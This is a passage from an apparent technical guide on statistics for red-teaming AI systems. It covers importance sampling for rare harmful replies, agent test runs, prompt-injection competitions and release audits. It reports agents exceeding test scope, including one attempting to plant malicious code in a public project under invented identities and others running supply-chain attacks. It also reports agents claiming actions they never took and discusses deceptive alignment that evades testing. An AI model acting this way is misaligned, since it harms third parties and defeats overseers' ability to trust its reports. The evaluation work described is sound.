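| B | 0.001% | 2% | 0.0005 | 20% | 0.00005 |

In 500 replies from the first copy, a tester should see about 100 harmful ones. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct answer. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Matching that precision by sampling the original model would take about 1.25 million replies.

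The second copy also gives a harmful reply about 20% of the time, but that reply is nearly always B. In 95% of tests with 500 replies, A never appears and the estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. In the other 5%, a single A pushes the estimate to about 18 times the true value. The average over many tests is still correct, but a tester who runs one test will probably conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is. The tester couldn't detect this error from the data, because the weights they see are all small and nearly identical.

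Weights are harder to keep stable for long replies, because a reply's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the copy's probability for every token in a 200-token reply is 5% too low, the weight is about 28,500 times too large.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to harmful replies. They create the less safe copy by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it runs. Two adjustments limit the weights. The first blends the copy's token probabilities with the original's. If the original supplies 10% of the blend, no token's ratio can exceed ten. The second uses the copy only for the first part of the reply. The original model generates the rest, where every token's ratio is one. The team set the strength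 of the steering and of both adjustments automatically, using a tenth of the queries.

They tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. They report that it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This reduction is far smaller than the 2,500-fold reduction in the invented example because no real copy raises the probability of every harmful reply equally.

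The evidence is weaker at the bottom of that range. The researchers calculated the reference value for each query from 10,000 direct samples. A query with a true probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful reply in that many samples, and they excluded queries that produced none. They acknowledge that the reference is unreliable for very rare events. Some of their estimates are far too small to confirm by sampling, including an estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft.

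A low estimate for one wording of a request does not guarantee a low estimate for other wordings. For the same request, one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to 0.15%. Across the whole set, rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. When the team drew 100 direct samples for each of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in the wording with the highest estimate.

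Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast risk on new queries. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The forecasts matched the results closely on the remaining queries. However, the team had split 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were paraphrases of requests in the first group. A harder test would have kept all the rewordings of each request in the same group. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any *τ* above the highest value in the sample, and the line from Jones and colleagues would be useful there.

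A judge's false positives matter even more when failures are this rare. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, a system that fails once in a million replies will appear to fail about a hundred times as often. Testers should have people read the replies flagged as harmful that have the largest weights, because these contribute most to the estimate.

### Earlier and later work on rare outputs

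An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used a problem simple enough that the estimates could be checked. The researchers fed random sequences of tokens to models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often the next token would be a particular target token. They always took the most likely next token, so only the input was random. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

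Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One raised the probability of individual input tokens that made the target more likely, and the other moved from one whole input to another by changing one token at a time. The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Recombining them is valid only if the two parts are independent.

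Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. The fourth method, which assumes a bell curve, barely beat guessing the same constant for every token. Changing individual tokens worked better on the smaller models, while searching whole inputs worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming search can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate how likely each input was under both the search and the original distribution. An ordinary search gives no failure rate because it lacks those two probabilities. Importance sampling still has the main weakness of a search, since it can't measure a failure it never finds. The recombination method can estimate a failure rate without finding any failures.

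Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reexamined these methods and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to overestimate. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. Whether this method beat recombination depended on the scoring rule. A rule that heavily penalized underestimates could favour recombination because it tends to overestimate.

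The latest work, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), extends importance sampling to rarer events. Yang and colleagues train the altered copy by changing the model's weights, with a penalty that discourages it from concentrating on a few ways of failing. For events rarer than one in ten million, they report average efficiency gains of more than 800 times over direct sampling, even with training included. The events were mostly the appearance of a chosen token in a short text, because the true probability is then easy to calculate, and the models had at most about 2.6 billion parameters. The results show that the method can work for events as rare as one in a billion, but not yet that it works for harmful behaviour in a large product. Yang and colleagues also warn that stable importance weights cannot prove that the copy has covered every way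 of failing.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Forecast from repeated replies (Jones and colleagues) | Text only |
| Forecast from a fixed sentence or keyword (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities for a reply that the tester supplies |
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Weights |
| Retrained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, with the ability to train them |
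| Search over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Weights, to calculate how each token affects the output |
| Recombination and staged thresholds (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations |

Several leading hosted models no longer return token probabilities, so outside testers can use only the first method. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of a given sentence also depends on that reasoning, which differs from run to run, so even with token probabilities, testers couldn't calculate the sentence's probability in one step.

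The text-only method is affordable if the failure isn't too rare. A sample of 1,000 queries with 100 replies each takes 100,000 replies. Jones and colleagues suggest generating fewer by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. But 100 replies are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero, so the method works only when at least ten queries fail often enough to measure.

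Chance can also create an apparent tail of high-risk queries where none exists. If all 1,000 queries had the same 1% elicitation probability, the highest measured rate would usually be 5% or 6%, and a line fitted to the top ten would wrongly predict even riskier ones. A tester should therefore resend the apparent top queries and fit the line to the new results. Some of the original top ten will fall out of the top ten, so it's best to retest the top 50 or so.

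Testers can also divide a failure into stages when the product's design allows it. Suppose a harmful request gets past the input filter once in 100 tries, the model answers one in 1,000 of those requests, and the output filter misses one in 50 of the answers. The overall probability is one in five million, although the tester never has to observe anything rarer than one in 1,000. The calculation is valid only if the tester measures each stage on cases that got through the previous one, since requests that get past the input filter may also be the ones that the model tends to answer. An outsider usually needs the developer's help to test the stages separately.

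An outside tester who needs estimates below about one in 10,000 should ask the developer for:

- importance-sampling estimates for an agreed list of queries, with the number of harmful replies behind each estimate and the largest weights
- results with each filter switched off in turn
- a random sample of real queries, or an offer to run the test on such a sample internally
- the number of failures found after release, so that the tester can compare it with the forecast.

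### Where the extrapolation can fail

Every forecast here assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and their experiments satisfied it because they drew each small sample from the same pool as the large set used to check the forecast. A language model wrote that pool from one set of instructions. Real queries vary far more. If one real query in a million belongs to a type that the test left out, and the product always fails on that type, a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures that curve fitting on the test results could not have predicted.

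Even with the right distribution, ten points may not show the shape of the tail. If the riskiest queries in the sample are all about one topic, the line describes that topic, and a rarer but more dangerous one may produce the worst queries at larger scales. A tester can check for this by fitting the line to 1,000 queries and seeing whether it predicts the worst of 10,000. A correct prediction makes a forecast for 100,000 more believable but gives much less support to one for a billion.

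The mixture of queries also changes after release, as attackers adapt to what works and customers find new uses for a product. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities on live queries as they arrive and updating the forecast. This would catch a gradual change but could miss a new attack that spreads in a day.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme case called deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is still in training and behaves well only if it finds them. If a model recognised 90% of test queries and never failed on those, but failed at its usual rate on the rest, the measured failure rate would be a tenth of the real one. Sending more test queries would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

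Wu and Hilton propose drawing inputs from a distribution wide enough to include anything the model might meet in real use, then estimating the tiny probability of a catastrophic output. They did not test this theoretical proposal on a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The forecasting experiments don't show how much such recognition affects the estimates, because neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues measured whether their models recognised the tests. The risk of recognition seems greatest for the two-option questions about power and self-preservation, which look little like ordinary use. Jones and colleagues caution that the answers may not reflect how a model behaves with open-ended prompts.

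A developer can look for the effect by replaying real users' messages alongside test queries written on the same topics. If the model fails much less often on the test queries, the developer has reason to distrust any forecast based on them, whether the model recognized the test or the queries were just worded unrealistically.

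## Testing agents that act over many steps

Most of the attempts described so far consist of a message and a reply. An AI agent instead works in a loop. The model chooses an action such as opening a file, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. An agent paying an invoice might search the inbox, open an attachment, look up the supplier and make a transfer. Any of these steps can contribute to paying a fraudster, so the success rate is measured over whole runs, each lasting from the first instruction until the agent stops or reaches a limit.

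Each step of an agent's run is partly random, because the model samples its output and the tools can behave differently each time. A search may return different pages, or a server may fail to respond. Runs can also take hours and cost hundreds of dollars, so testers often do only a few.

### From a failure per step to a failure per run

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing 20 steps without a failure is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%, so the chance of at least one failure is 33%.

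The steps of a real run depend on one another. The model's input includes its earlier actions, so an agent that wrongly concludes at step 3 that it may use a colleague's password will probably act on the same conclusion at step 4. Its changes to files and accounts also persist. Dependence can also help, because an agent that has spotted one fraudulent email may distrust the next. The table shows how much dependence matters when the average failure rate is 2% per step.

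| How the failures fall over 20 steps | Runs with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 2% of runs fail at every step, the rest never | 2% |
| Independently at each step | 33% |
| Never more than one in the same run | 40% |

Testers should therefore measure the failure rate per run directly. The step data are still useful for finding where failures begin. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the chance that a run fails at step *t*, given that it has not failed before. Whether or not the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *T* steps is

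1 − (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *h<sub>T</sub>*)

If 150 runs have no failures before step 12 and six of them fail at that step, the estimate of *h*<sub>12</sub> is 4%. Runs that have already finished safely stay in the count. When runs take different routes, step 12 may mean different things, so the tester can use milestones instead, such as the first time a system denies the agent access.

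### Setting up and scoring a run

1. Write down the task, the starting state, the tools, the limits on time and computing, and the actions that count as failures. The limits belong in the configuration because they affect the result. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, found that raising the cap on computing changes the capability that a test measures.
2. Before each run, restore everything that an earlier run could have changed, including files, accounts, the agent's stored memory and anything it posted outside the test environment.
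3. Record every action with its exact arguments, the tool's response and the time. Save copies of the environment along the way.
4. Score the final state, with a program where possible. For example, a program can compare a bank balance before and after the run.
5. Score the steps separately, because some harm leaves no trace in the final state. The agent may have read a confidential file or made a transfer and then reversed it.
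6. Count the runs that crashed or reached a limit, and state how the success rate treats them.

The log matters because an agent's own account can be false. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) tested agents that manage a user's payments, messages and passwords in simulated apps. A language model impersonated people the user might trust and tried to talk each agent into sending money or revealing sensitive information. The researchers identified transfers and leaks from the environment's logs. They also used a model judge to count the times an agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as saying it had called the police without using any tool. On the Chinese tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims and GPT-6 made 54. Someone who read only the conversations could have mistaken many of these claims for real defensive actions.

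A yes-or-no score also doesn't show the size of the harm. When the attacker added prompt injections to its messages, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 48.8%, but the user's average loss per task fell from ¥1,207 to ¥506.

### Ten failures in 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations over the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI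 found no evidence of resulting harm.

Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval is calculated as if the runs were independent draws from a single population, but the rate differs greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
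| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The pooled 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all seven models had received the same number of runs and each had failed at its observed rate, the pooled figure would have been 3.4%, which is outside the interval. The tasks also varied, because the runs used two networks and some had a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks this prompt may have encouraged the behaviour, although agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

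Even the interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Starting each run on a fresh virtual machine would not have removed those messages. Counting actions instead of runs would make the problem worse, because most of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI catalogued belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5.

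The failure criteria also needed more detail. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not include rules for their use of the internet.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test of GPT-6 Astra, run before the model's release with its cyber classifiers off. AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment. The model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

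The precision of these percentages depends on the number of runs. A rate of 29.2% could come from 14 successes in 48 runs, with an interval of 18% to 43%, or from 140 in 480, with an interval of 25% to 33%. According to AISI, the main limitation is that signs of a simulation may have changed the model's behavior.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replications of the July test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Its reasoning was also invalid in the original incident, when the targets were real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

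### Restarting from saved states

When failures are rare, most full runs tell the tester little about them. A cheaper approach is to save the state of a run at a point where failures tend to begin and start many continuations from there. If every failure passes through such a point, then

chance of failure = chance of reaching the point × chance of failure from there

Engineers who simulate rare breakdowns call this method splitting. In an invented example, a tester makes 500 full runs, and in ten of them a system denies the agent access and the agent starts looking for another way in. The tester saves those ten states and runs ten continuations from each, and 40 of the 100 continuations fail. The estimated failure rate is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. The full runs alone would produce about four failures, and the standard error would be about half the estimate. The continuations reduce it to about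 a third of the estimate, provided the ten states are equally risky. It would take about 1,100 full runs to reach that precision without splitting.

Further continuations would add little precision, because only ten runs reached the point, and that alone leaves a standard error of about 31% of the estimate. The tester would do better to save an earlier state that more runs reach and restart in two stages. Continuations from the same state form a cluster because they share a history, so the tester should resample whole saved states when calculating an interval.

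A saved state has to include the model's full input as well as the files, accounts and running programs. Restoring the input may be impossible on a hosted service that hides the model's reasoning.

For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic studied the July incident by restarting the test from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% is the chance of an attack given everything that had happened by then. Over full runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind only 21% of the time. The gap shows how strongly earlier steps can shape later ones. This influence also limits the comparison with other models, since a model that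 continues another's transcript starts from a situation it might never have reached itself.

Restarts also allow controlled experiments, because the tester can change one fact and keep the rest of the history. AISI's researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. A summary leaves out details that a full saved state would keep, so the rate after a summary may differ from the rate in an uninterrupted run.

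The aim of both investigations was to explain a failure that had already occurred, which is easier than estimating how often one will occur. A team that wants to use restarts for estimation should first try them on a failure common enough to measure with full runs, and check that the two estimates agree.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

Every attempt in a large public competition also began partway through a task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, as in the US government's hijacking test. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call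 several tools.

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed the attack from the user. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply. The success rates therefore understate how often the agents took harmful actions.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now superseded. These rates depend on the participants' choices as well as the models. Participants chose which scenarios to attack and could reuse attacks that had worked on another model. They also chose when to submit an attempt for judging, after reading the agent's reply. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and the published rates count attempts that were never submitted as failures. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

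Skill was also uneven. The organisers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of those groups each came entirely from one person. The published 95% interval for tool-using agents, 4.68% to 4.96%, is probably a poor guide to what a different crowd would achieve. Participants averaged 585 attempts each, so an intraclass correlation of only 0.01 would make the standard error of the overall rate about 2.6 times as large, by the earlier formula for clusters.

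The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates, because the organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the rates showed no clear relationship with the number of attackers. But the ranking depends partly on the attacks. When the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, but Qwen3 VL (53%) overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) as the most vulnerable. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally worked on, which is expected because an attack needed only one success, possibly a lucky one, to enter the collection.

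Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants knew more about the agent's task than real attackers would. But the rates are averages from an open competition, and such averages, as noted earlier, understate what a skilled attacker can do. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

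### When only a few runs are affordable

A competition can collect so many attempts because each one is short. Runs on Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which AISI tests hacking ability, take much longer. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the lower price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

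Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do the task but weak evidence that it almost always will.

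Many tests make only three runs per condition. If an agent's true failure rate on a task is 20%, three independent runs give these results:

| Failures in three runs | Measured rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 67% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.8% |

The tester is more likely than not to see no failure. Two teams that each ran this agent three times would report different failure rates 58% of the time. Real agents also vary between runs. On 11 of the 48 analytical tasks mentioned earlier, the agent's three attempts gave mixed results.

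Three runs per task can still be worthwhile when the test covers many tasks, because chance differences partly cancel out in the average. Even then, a small gap between two models is weak evidence of a real difference. For example, He and colleagues report rates of 16.9% for GPT-6 and 18.1% for GPT-5.4. These correspond to 27 and 29 of the 160 Chinese tasks, and each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

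Each of He and colleagues' tasks took about an hour to design. When a run costs much less than an hour of a specialist's time, the earlier formula for dividing a budget therefore favours repeating each task several times. On a network like Zero Energy, where every run is expensive, a tester might make one or two full runs of each task and spend the rest of the budget continuing runs from the points where agents began to go wrong. AISI has also released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

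## Comparing versions and noticing when the system has changed

A developer who receives a red-team report usually changes something, such as the system prompt or a filter, and then wants to know whether the failure rate has fallen. Both the old and new rates are uncertain. If the old version fails 10 times in 100 attempts and the new one fails 5 times in 100, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 percentage points, so the apparent 5-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

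### How many attempts a comparison takes

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the true failure rates of the two versions and *p̄* their average, and suppose the tester makes *n* independent attempts on each version. If the versions were equally safe, the standard error of the measured difference would be √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*). A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. The power of the test is the chance that it detects a real difference. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, which gives

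*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | about 60 |
| 10% | 2% | about 140 |
| 10% | 5% | about 435 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

It takes many more attempts to confirm that a new version has halved the failure rate when that rate was already low. The attempts must also be independent, so ten runs of one prompt count as fewer than ten attempts.

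### Sending the same prompts to both versions

A paired design needs fewer attempts. The tester sends the same prompts to both versions and looks at the prompts whose result changed. For example, the tester might send 500 prompts once to each version.

| | New version fails | New version is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 20 | 30 |
| Old version is safe | 5 | 445 |

On the same 500 prompts, the old version fails 10% of the time and the new one 5%. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the 35 prompts on which the results differ. The old version alone fails on 30 of these, and the new version alone fails on 5. If the change had made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each prompt, and a split this uneven would occur about once in 45,000 tests. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, compared with 1.7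 for two separate sets of 500 prompts. With this pattern of results, about 220 shared prompts would give 80% power to detect the difference, half the number needed in each of two separate sets.

Pairing works because an unusually easy or hard prompt affects both rates, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out. This also makes repeated runs more useful than they are for measuring a single system. Let *D* be the variance between prompts in the *change* in success probability, and let *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> be the within-prompt variances of the two versions. With *m* prompts run *r* times on each version, the variance of the difference is

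(*D* + (*W*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>)/*r*) / *m*

If the change lowers every prompt's success probability by a similar amount, *D* is small and repeats remove most of the remaining error.

The tester should alternate between the versions during the same period, so that a fault at the provider affects both. Human labellers shouldn't know which version wrote a reply. The tester should also measure the judge's error rates separately for each version, because they can differ.

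Developers often retest only the prompts that succeeded the first time, which can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of succeeding, and about 100 succeed on the first run. If the developer changes nothing and reruns those 100, only about ten will succeed, an apparent improvement of 90%. Rerunning those 100 prompts on the old version as well reveals the error, because about ten will succeed there too.

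### Why a fix needs fresh attacks

A filter built from 50 reported prompts may block those 50 and little else. A team can check by testing the filter on three sets of attacks. The success rates below are invented.

| Attacks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompts | 80% | 2% |
| New wordings of the same requests | 70% | 30% |
| Attacks tuned separately against each version | 60% | 55% |

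A team with these results has fixed the reported vulnerabilities but has barely hindered an attacker who adapts. Even the small improvement in the last row may not be real, because distinguishing 60% from 55% takes about 1,500 independent trials per version.

For the last row, the attackers need the same budget against each version, and the team should score their attacks on held-out goals. Reusing attacks tuned on the old version would favour the new one. The CAISI hijacking test showed that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a system will resist new ones. The team should also send harmless requests to both versions, since a system that refuses everything would pass all three tests.

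### Release checks with a tolerated failure rate

Software teams often run a list of tests before each release and block the release if any test fails. This works badly for a system that fails at random. If each of 200 prompts has a 1% chance of failing, the check will block 87% of releases. A team that reruns the check until it passes will eventually release almost any version.

A better check starts from two failure rates, one the team can tolerate and one it must catch. With rates of 1% and 5%, for example, the team makes 181 independent attempts and releases the version if it fails in no more than four of them.

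| True failure rate | Chance that the version passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 3% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% |

The right rates depend on the harm, so a team might tolerate a 1% failure rate for rude replies and a far lower one for leaked addresses. For some harms, one confirmed failure should be enough to block a release. Even under that rule, a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, given by the rule of three.

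The tolerated failure rate should stay the same across releases. If a team checks only whether each version is detectably worse than the last, the failure rate could rise by half a percentage point in each of ten releases, or five points in all, without the team detecting it.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

The sample sizes above assume that the tester analyses the results once, at the end. Suppose two versions are equally safe and a tester compares them at the 5% significance level. If the tester analyses the data after each fifth of the attempts and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten equally spaced analyses, it is about 19%. The chance rises because the measured difference fluctuates randomly, and a tester who stops as soon as it is significant never collects the data that might have made it insignificant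 again.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who checks continuously and never has to stop is certain to get a false alarm eventually. The problem is common in red teaming because testers often use the results they have just seen to decide what to try next and when to stop.

### Testing as a running bet

Anytime-valid tests remain reliable however often the tester looks. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet against the claim that the system is safe enough. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most 1%, and the tester suspects it is 5%. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every run:

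- After a failure, multiply by 0.05/0.01, or 5.
- After a clean run, multiply by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

The tester rejects the claim if the score reaches 20. In this invented run, failures occur on attempts 10, 25 and 40.

| After attempt | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | nine clean runs | 0.69 |
| 10 | failure | 3.4 |
| 24 | 14 more clean runs | 1.9 |
| 25 | failure | 9.7 |
| 39 | 14 more clean runs | 5.4 |
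| 40 | failure | 27 |

The tester stops at attempt 40. Any three failures within the first 47 runs would have been enough, since 5³ × (0.95/0.99)<sup>44</sup> is 20.4.

The threshold of 20 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

so the bet is fair, and at any lower rate the tester loses on average. No stopping rule can turn a fair bet into a profitable one. If the score had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a tester who stopped there would finish with an average score above 1, which is impossible. This result is Ville's inequality. It also allows the tester to choose each prompt in the light of earlier results, provided that, if the claim is true, the next attempt never has more than a 1% chance of failing.

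If the true rate is 5%, the score takes between 73 and 112 runs on average to reach 20, whereas the release check always takes 181.

The same score can support a release. The score for the opposite bet, against a failure rate of at least 5%, is 1 divided by the first score, so it reaches 20 when the first falls to 0.05. That takes 73 clean runs in a row, and each failure adds about 39 to the number of clean runs needed. A tester who fixed the number of runs in advance could rule out a 5% rate with 59 clean runs, so being able to stop at any time requires 14 more runs here. The plan still needs a maximum number of runs, because at a true failure rate of about 2.5% the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test could go on for a long time without an answer.

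The judge's errors count toward the failure rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, those errors alone would use up the whole failure allowance, even for a perfectly safe system, so people should confirm each failure before it changes the score.

### Choosing where to look during the audit

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues apply this kind of bet to audits in which the auditor looks for weak spots, often with only 10 to 50 cases. They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs that is large enough to matter (at least 5% of all inputs in their experiments) and where the system's average performance is below a threshold. At each step, the auditor picks a suspicious subgroup, draws a random case from it and updates the score.

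The audit tests two opposing claims, that the system has no failure mode and that the auditor's strategy will find one within a set budget. Rejecting the claim of no failure mode shows that the system has a weakness, while rejecting the auditor's claim shows only that the system passed this particular audit. A pass means that the whole system has no failure mode only if the auditor is good enough to find any that exists. The researchers also prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's claim before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure on the last case.

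An auditor learns during the audit, so early bets tend to lose. The most successful version of the method therefore estimates the failure rate as results arrive and spreads its initial stake over many possible starting points, so that early losses don't use it all up.

The main experiment used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with simulated systems that did worse on chemistry. Across 100 simulations per setting, the adaptive audits found the weakness far more often than audits that fixed their sampling in advance, which often passed a flawed system. An auditor who knew the exact location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases, so the paper's claim that 20 cases can sometimes be enough probably depends on good prior knowledge.

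A second experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, against a threshold of 83%. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were. The same version of the method again needed the fewest cases of any auditor except one with prior knowledge.

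Neither experiment involved attacks. A red team could treat harm categories or languages as subgroups, but the method requires each case to be a random draw from its subgroup, which rules out prompts that somebody refined until they worked.

### When the provider may have changed the model

All these comparisons assume the tester knows which system is answering. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and an intermediary that resells access to many models can send some or all requests to a cheaper one. Hosted services also hide many of their settings, so the tester has to look for changes in the replies.

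A single reply seldom reveals a change, but a tester can send the same prompt many times and compare the distribution of replies with a reference. Requests for random output work well because they have no correct answer for models to agree on. For example, researchers asked two sizes of the open model Qwen3 for a random number from 1 to 100. The 8-billion-parameter version answered 42 in 92% of replies. The 1.7-billion-parameter version almost always restated the question first, so software that extracted the first number from each reply recorded a 1 in 99.9% of cases.

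*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) turns this idea into an audit called IRIS. The auditor collects replies from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from possible substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Before querying the suspect service, the auditor runs a small pilot on these known models to determine how many queries the audit needs. If the service replaces the model only some of the time, the auditor counts replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. To estimate the share of replies that came from the substitute, the auditor applies the same correction that testers use for a judge's errors, with the advertised model's share of unusual replies as the false-positive rate and the substitute's share as the true-positive rate.

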